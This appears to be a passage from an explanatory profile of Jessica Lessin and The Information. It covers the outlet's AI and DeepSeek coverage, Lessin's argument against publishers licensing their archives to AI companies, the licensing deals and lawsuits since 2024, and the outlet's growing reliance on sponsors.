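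The amounts at stake were much larger a year later, when the forum took place at the New York Stock Exchange on April 27, 2026. Technology companies were trying to raise hundreds of billions of dollars that year for data centers. Ashley MacNeill of Vista Equity Partners, Jon Redmond of Discovery Capital and Michael Harris of the exchange appeared together. The Information reported that investors worried a poor stock market debut by SpaceX, or possibly by Anthropic or OpenAI, could disrupt the wider AI boom.

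Pasricha also interviewed guests at the exchange that day for TITV, The Information's live video show. Glenn Hutchins, a co-founder of the investment firm Silver Lake, discussed the renegotiated agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI and described software companies' debt as a "melting ice cube." Arvindh Kumar of the private equity firm EQT talked about introducing AI at companies owned by private equity firms. According to The Information, he warned that "probabilistic" mistakes could be fatal in business software. An AI model's output depends on probability, so the model can be right most of the time and still fail at a task that a company needs done correctly every time.

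Brown was less impressed with his own guests and did not flatter them. In his newsletter two days later, The Information described how he had asked a panel of bankers and investors about risks in the market and got "near silence." This seems inconsistent with the news report about investors' concerns, although the two may describe different sessions.

### China and DeepSeek

Lessin traces her outlet's China coverage to a trip she took there in 2016. On August 5 of that year, she announced that she had hired Shai Oster from Bloomberg as the outlet's first Asia bureau chief, based in Hong Kong. Oster had reported from China for the Wall Street Journal, where he shared in a Pulitzer Prize. The hire also had a commercial reason, since Asia was one of the fastest-growing regions for subscriptions, according to The Information's *Information Forms Asia Bureau Hires Shai Oster*. In a statement that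 Talking Biz News quoted, Lessin said that technology and finance executives among her subscribers wanted to understand the Asian market better.

The bureau covered Chinese AI before ChatGPT existed. For example, The Information reported that SenseTime, then China's biggest AI company, was going ahead with a smaller share sale in Hong Kong despite being on a US government blacklist. Oster also launched a Chinese-language newsletter, which he told Telum Media would bring more direct conversation between Silicon Valley and China (*Telum Talks To… Shai Oster, Asia Bureau Chief, The Information*). Jing Yang, another former Journal reporter, took over as bureau chief in July 2023 (Roush, 2023, *The Information hires Yang as Asia bureau chief*), four days before AI Agenda began.

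DeepSeek made this investment look farsighted. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021 as a side project and founded DeepSeek in 2023 (Ma, 2025, *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup*). In January 2025, DeepSeek's cheap and capable models caused a sell-off in American technology shares, with Nvidia falling 17% on January 27 alone.

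Lessin said on a podcast in September 2026 that her reporters in China "were the first to report about DeepSeek." Roush (2026) quoted the remark in *The Information's Lessin explains its growth* without checking it. Taken literally, it is wrong, because the Chinese outlet Waves (暗涌Waves) published an interview with Liang about DeepSeek on May 23, 2023, now available in English as *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). *High Flyer*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, also cites a story on High-Flyer's AI work that Yicai Global had published by the end of 2023.

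The Information's earliest traceable story on DeepSeek is from June 2024, more than a year after the Waves interview. It is also by Palazzolo, not one of the reporters in Hong Kong. In AI Agenda, she wrote that American researchers thought pundits were underestimating China, and that US export restrictions had pushed Chinese developers to find their own methods. Her example was DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a programming model released the day before. The Information noted High-Flyer's statement that the model had beaten leading ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on several standard tests.

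The Information's coverage of DeepSeek seven months before the market sell-off was still valuable to subscribers, especially those who owned Nvidia shares. Palazzolo wrote about DeepSeek again on December 30, 2024. On January 26, 2025, the day before the sell-off, she and Kalley Huang reported that AI researchers at Meta were in "panic mode" over it.

Lessin's claim better fits The Information's later coverage of DeepSeek. Juro Osawa had covered Chinese technology for the Journal, according to The Information's *Juro Osawa*. In March 2025, he and his colleague Qianer Liu reported that DeepSeek had barred some researchers from traveling abroad. That December, six people told The Information that the company was developing its next model on smuggled Nvidia chips. In April 2026, the Hong Kong reporters revealed that DeepSeek was seeking outside money for the first time. It raised $7.4 billion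 in a round completed in June, according to The Information.

The timing of some scoops was less reliable. On January 9, 2026, The Information reported that DeepSeek expected to release its V4 model "in the coming weeks." Twelve weeks later, on April 3, the model was still not out, and Liu wrote that it was likely within the next few weeks. DeepSeek may have changed its plans.

### Money, products and safety

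The Information covers AI mainly as a business. In late January 2026, Sri Muppidi reported how much Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and SoftBank might each put into OpenAI's $100 billion fundraising, which eventually reached $110 billion. In December 2025, the Hong Kong bureau covered Tencent's hiring of AI researchers from its rival ByteDance. The publication also regularly covers new models and their prices. Lessin's own interests are similar. After interviewing Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, at Davos, she told subscribers that his comments on data centers, OpenAI, advertising and Amazon's chips had interested her most.

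This focus suits readers who must decide what to buy or fund, but it does not guarantee good predictions. In February 2025, a year before investors put the $110 billion into OpenAI, Palazzolo wrote that AI Agenda's 2023 case against investing in language model developers had largely proved right, because cheap rivals were threatening the developers' profit margins.

AI safety is much less prominent. Between December 31, 2025, and May 13, 2026, 13 of the 20 issues of Brown's newsletter were mainly about AI, judging by their headlines and opening lines. None of the 20 headlines was about safety, and neither were the headlines of 50 stories that The Information filed under DeepSeek, dated from December 2024 to April 2026. In one of those stories, *Is DeepSeek an Extinction Event?*, Palazzolo was writing about the threat to AI developers, venture capitalists, Nvidia and cloud companies.

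These counts probably understate the total, because safety stories would be rare anyway in a finance newsletter or on a page about one Chinese company. Articles can also discuss risk without mentioning it in the headline.

In 2026, government action began to bring the subject to the front of the site. In June, The Information reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model because of security concerns. Another headline that month was about concerns Jassy had raised over an Anthropic model before a government crackdown. On June 26, Yang, Liu and Osawa described how Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, had "spooked" DeepSeek and led it to raise money.

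## Lessin on publishers' AI deals, and the business since 2024

OpenAI and its rivals trained their models partly on news articles they had copied without asking or paying. Some publishers responded by signing licensing deals that let AI companies use their articles, usually for money, to train models or answer users. The New York Times instead sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Lessin's reporters covered the dispute, and she had a stake in it as a publisher.

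In early 2023, Lessin asked on The Information's subscriber forum how publishers should respond to AI that used their work. "Kinda feels like deja vu all over again," she wrote. Other posts from around that time, on her Information profile, show what she was comparing it to. She recalled that Meta had been reluctant to pay publishers because of the precedent, and then did so through a separate news product. She also wondered why smart technologists kept thinking they could "fix" the news business after Google's many attempts and Facebook Paper, a defunct reading app.

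### The Atlantic essay

In May 2024, Lessin told publishers not to sign deals with AI companies in an essay for The Atlantic, *Media Companies Are Making a Huge Mistake With AI*. The Associated Press, Axel Springer and the Financial Times already had deals with OpenAI, and News Corp, which owns the Journal, had just signed one.

Lessin started with publishers' earlier dealings with technology companies. Publishers had spent heavily on iPad editions that helped Apple sell iPads, taken Google's money to make articles free through search, and produced video shows for Facebook, which later cancelled them. Each time, she argued, the technology company got what it wanted and the publisher did not. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalism Zero*, research by Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism similarly described technology companies' financial support for news as inadequate, sporadic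 and conditional.

The comparison has a weakness, because a publisher that turned down Facebook's video money made no videos for Facebook, while turning down OpenAI does not undo the copying that has already happened. Louis Dreyfus, chief executive of the French newspaper Le Monde, told the Wall Street Journal that he signed because AI companies would otherwise use the paper's work anyway "without any benefit for us." A column in the Taipei Times (2024) quoted his remark approvingly.

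Lessin argued that publishers had a legal claim and were giving it away. "These deals amount to settling without litigation," she wrote, in a passage that Digiday's *The pros and cons of publishers’ AI licensing deals* quoted. She accused publishers of "absolving AI companies of theft," according to GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI*. The Times had asked a court to decide whether the copying was illegal. The Taipei Times column also called the deals settlements and assumed that they barred publishers from suing. Business Insider described them as partly a settlement for past use and partly a license for new articles, which ChatGPT needs to answer questions about current events.

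Lessin also objected that publishers were lending their credibility to companies building products "quite clearly intended to replace them." OpenAI had promised to credit and link to the articles it used, but readers who already have the answer may not click the links.

Lessin concluded that it was "too early" to license journalism for "relative pennies." She argued that publishers should be patient and stop expecting technology companies to rescue them. The blog post *The Fatal Flaw in Publishers' OpenAI Deals* reached the same conclusion, adding that AI companies do not value fact-checked articles more than others. Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, was more encouraging. He told Digiday that a model needs current information to give timely answers. If so, publishers' bargaining power comes more from future articles than from their archives, and they keep it even after AI companies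 have copied their existing work.

It is hard to say whether the publishers were paid pennies. The Information had reported that OpenAI was offering some publishers $1 million to $5 million a year. News Corp's deal was reportedly worth up to $250 million over five years, including credit for using OpenAI's products. Simon called the contracts "a black box" because outsiders knew little about what each publisher had handed over.

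Refusing was also easier for Lessin than for many of the people she advised. The Information made most of its money from subscriptions and kept most of its work behind a paywall. Publishers that relied on free articles and search traffic had much more to lose from chatbots and less time to wait for a better offer.

### Thompson's defense

On May 29, days after the essay appeared in The Atlantic, the magazine and Vox Media each announced a deal with OpenAI. The Atlantic said that ChatGPT would credit its articles and link to them, and that the magazine would help shape how OpenAI's future products presented news. Literary Hub's *More media companies are making deals with OpenAI* quoted Lessin's essay to criticize The Atlantic for its deal and urged readers to unsubscribe.

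Nicholas Thompson, The Atlantic's chief executive, defended the decision that July in an interview with Nilay Patel, editor of the technology site The Verge. *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI* (Willison, 2024) quoted Thompson's argument that the magazine was helping the industry by "making deals and setting a market." Thompson thought the contract would make it easier for The Atlantic to sign with other AI companies and for other publishers to sign with OpenAI. He also thought it made the Times more likely to win its lawsuit.

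The last claim makes sense under American copyright law. AI companies defend their copying as fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Courts judging that defense consider whether the copying harms the market for the original work, which can include the market for licensing it. Signed contracts are evidence that AI companies will pay for articles, and therefore that taking articles for free deprives publishers of income.

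Thompson's argument is good, but the same contracts also suggest a price. If the early signers accepted too little, they made it harder for later publishers to ask for more. Lessin's plan to be patient works only if many publishers wait together, because one publisher's refusal barely affects an AI company that can get similar articles elsewhere. By the time she wrote, publishers plainly were not waiting together. The Rebooting, a newsletter about the media business, compared them to Robert E. Lee at Appomattox, surrendering because they had no leverage left and hoping for generous terms.

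Some of The Atlantic's journalists were unhappy too. In a letter to management quoted in Futurism's *At What Cost*, they objected that OpenAI had demanded reporters' notes and interview memos in its litigation with another publication.

In December 2024, Thompson discussed the falling value of training data at a Reuters conference in New York, according to *The 'Plummeting' Value of Training Data* (Pachal, 2024). A falling price favors the publishers who sold early over those who followed Lessin's advice to wait. It also makes renewals look doubtful. Francesco Marconi, a computational journalist, had warned in Digiday that once an AI company finishes training on an archive, it has little incentive to pay for it again.

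### Deals and lawsuits since 2024

The market has grown, as Thompson hoped, though it is unclear how much The Atlantic's contract contributed. The *AI Licensing Tracker*, kept by the public relations site Everything-PR, lists Meta, Microsoft and Google among the newer buyers, along with a reported deal between Anthropic and the Associated Press in November 2026. It puts most mid-size deals at $5 million to $25 million a year, well above the early OpenAI offers that The Information had reported. These figures are mostly unconfirmed and cover publishers of very different sizes, but they give some support to Lessin's view that 2024 was too early to sell.

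The results at USA Today Co., the newspaper chain, show why publishers sign AI deals and why they cannot rely on the income. Its revenue from AI partnerships, other licensing and syndication was $54.2 million in the first half of 2026. Agreements with Meta and Microsoft helped that revenue more than double in the first quarter from a year earlier. But PPC Land's *USA Today Co. loses 22 million monthly unique visitors in one quarter* calculated that about $33.8 million of the total came in the first quarter and only $20.4 million in the second. The company was also losing the audience its advertisers pay to reach.

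The Times case is ongoing. In 2025 Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss the paper's main copyright claims. The Times has also licensed its work to Amazon, for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. In a 2026 speech published as *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how) news publishers should fight AI platforms*, Sulzberger said the Times was not against AI, which his staff use, and had a history of "respectful partnerships" with technology companies.

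Lessin had presented signing an AI deal as giving up the right to fight. The Times has signed and sued, with different companies, and Everything-PR lists News Corp and CNN as having done the same. Newsday and the Seattle Times have also sued OpenAI. In Brazil, Folha de S.Paulo reportedly settled its lawsuit against OpenAI with a licensing deal in May 2026.

In their arguments, neither Lessin nor Thompson addresses who gets the money. *Two more newsrooms are suing OpenAI. It's complicated* points out that most journalists do not own what they write, so lawsuits and licenses mainly benefit the companies that employ them.

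The Information has not announced a licensing deal of its own.

### Her other statements about AI

Most of Lessin's other comments about AI concern particular companies, executives and products. In February 2023, after she and Jon Victor reported that Elon Musk planned an "anti-woke" rival to ChatGPT, she told subscribers that some AI leaders wanted to deal with bias by letting users personalize their chatbots. She said that sounded like "encouraging echo chambers."

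Lessin's June 7, 2023, column, *This Is How Sam Altman Works the Press and Congress. I Know From Experience*, opens with Altman warning her about a new technology that "a creep could abuse." He told her the industry had to propose solutions to "keep from getting legislated out of business." Lessin then asks readers, "Sound familiar?" Altman had testified about AI in the Senate three weeks earlier. Many politicians were welcoming his calls for regulation, but Lessin was clearly less impressed. She was criticizing how he lobbied, and in the column's opening she takes no position on what the rules should be. She does not appear to have published her own view on how dangerous AI is or how governments should regulate it.

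In a forum post from around 2024, which The Information lists, Lessin asked whether there was a bubble in chip start-ups. She wrote that they all seemed to have a great story, but wondered how they would all grow when supplies were so tight. She was also keen to try OpenAI's o1 model, which her reporters had written about before its release.

On December 19, 2025, Lessin discussed her predictions for 2026 on her company's video show, including major layoffs at technology companies and momentum for Google's Gemini (The Information, 2025). Neither prediction was especially daring, and "momentum" is too vague to check.

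A month later she tried AI on her own reporting. While waiting at an airport after the World Economic Forum in Davos, she gave Claude Cowork, an Anthropic tool for office work, the transcripts of most of her conversations there. She wanted it to find the main themes and make slides for a presentation to Pro subscribers. Her column about the experiment in The Information was about what Claude had missed, and according to its subtitle, people still had "a distinct value" to offer. Using Anthropic's product is different from selling the company an archive, but it still meant giving reporting material to a company that her newsroom covers.

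### Deep Research and TITV

In July 2025, The Information launched Deep Research, a chatbot that draws on the outlet's reporting. The site advertises it with the line "In-depth insights in seconds."

Deep Research fits the advice in Lessin's essay. Under a licensing deal, people ask ChatGPT or another company's chatbot questions, and the publisher has to hope some of them follow a link. Deep Research users are already on The Information's site. They might still not open the article if the answer is good, but The Information keeps them as customers and learns what its readers want to know.

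TITV, a live video news show hosted by Akash Pasricha, started on July 14 of the same year. It mixes interviews with discussion of the day's stories. The December episode with Lessin's predictions also featured an executive from the accounting firm PwC discussing media and online shopping. The Information expects its reporters to take part, and its advertisement for a job covering investors, *Reporter, Big Money and Tech*, includes appearing on TITV among the duties. Video gives subscribers another reason to stay and gives the company something new to sell to sponsors.

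### Growth from advertisers

Sponsors have become important to the business. In September 2026, Lessin told Dylan Byers, host of the podcast The Grill Room, that revenue and profit had risen 30% in the first half of the year. The growth came from advertising and sponsorship. Subscriptions were holding up, but she called them "definitely the harder part of the business." Roush reported that she put overall growth in 2025 in the "high 20s."

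Lessin gave no dollar amounts and did not say how much of the total came from advertisers. In 2022, subscriptions sold to individuals made up about 85% of revenue. With that mix, if subscriptions stayed flat, all other revenue would have to triple for the total to grow by 30%. This rough calculation suggests that either advertising and sponsorship were already a much bigger part of The Information before 2026, or subscriptions were growing as well.

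In early 2025, two feature writers, Julia Black and Paris Martineau, lost their jobs. Martineau wrote that the company had laid her off along with two-thirds of the features team. Lessin replied on X that there were "no layoffs." Cartwright and Somaiya, who write the media newsletter Breaker, linked the departures to "a tough subscription business." Two departures are weak evidence of financial trouble, particularly in a year when the company grew by more than a quarter, but Lessin's later remark about subscriptions makes the link more plausible.

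The Information's business has changed considerably since 2013, when Lessin presented subscriptions as the alternative to chasing advertising money. The publication now sells what it calls "premium advertising opportunities for brands" and has a section for partner content. In her letter on its About page, Lessin still describes its formula as "100 percent" aligned with its readers.

Lessin's complaint in 2013 was about advertising that pays by the pageview, so accepting sponsorship does not simply reverse her position. A company that sponsors a newsletter for investors and executives pays to reach those readers, and many more casual readers would add little. Reporters can therefore still spend weeks on one story. But sponsorship does bring back the risk that a newsroom will cover the companies that pay it less critically.

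Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud have both been sponsors of The Information. They rent out the computing power that AI companies need, so Lessin and her reporters often write about them. Lessin also interviewed Amazon's Andy Jassy at Davos. Any technology editor would have wanted that interview, but her company has taken money from his cloud division.

"Like other publications, we do sometimes do business deals with companies that we cover," Lessin writes on the About page, giving event sponsorships as an example. "Those never affect coverage." This assurance is harder for readers to check than the old ban on sponsors appearing on stage. The stated policy includes no rule on whether a story about a sponsor will mention the sponsorship, or on who decides if a sponsor complains.

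There is no public evidence that either company has bought gentler coverage. The Information still publishes exclusives about both, including one on Google's plans for a "Frozen" chip to run its AI models more efficiently, although Google had little reason to mind that story. The Information's sources of revenue are a better reason for concern. Lessin used to answer doubts about her independence by saying that subscribers would not pay for soft coverage. They still provide much of the income, but if growth comes from advertisers, subscribers have less power to punish her for soft coverage.

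### The newsroom in late 2026

Lessin has been spending some of the money on editors and reporters. In March 2026 she hired Jason Dean, who had run global technology coverage at the Journal for nearly a decade, as San Francisco bureau chief. In her memo to staff, published in *The Information hires Dean as San Francisco bureau chief* (Roush, 2026), she described a growing newsroom. By October, The Information claimed 700,000 "active readers" in its job advertisements, a count that includes people who do not pay.

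On October 15, Lessin announced a reorganization of the senior editors. Martin Peers, her former editor at the Journal, moved from co-executive editor to editor-at-large, with the job of expanding the newsletters. Nick Wingfield, who had come from the New York Times in 2018 and most recently run features, replaced him, according to *The Information Promotes Nick Wingfield to Co-Executive Editor* (Katz, 2026). Amir Efrati is the other co-executive editor.

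These promotions led to two more. Meredith Mazzilli became finance editor. Abram Brown moved from the weekend magazine to Wingfield's old job in features, as Roush (2026) also reported in *The Information taps Brown as features editor*. Lessin remains owner, chief executive and editor-in-chief, so the newsroom and the sponsorship sales staff both still answer to her.
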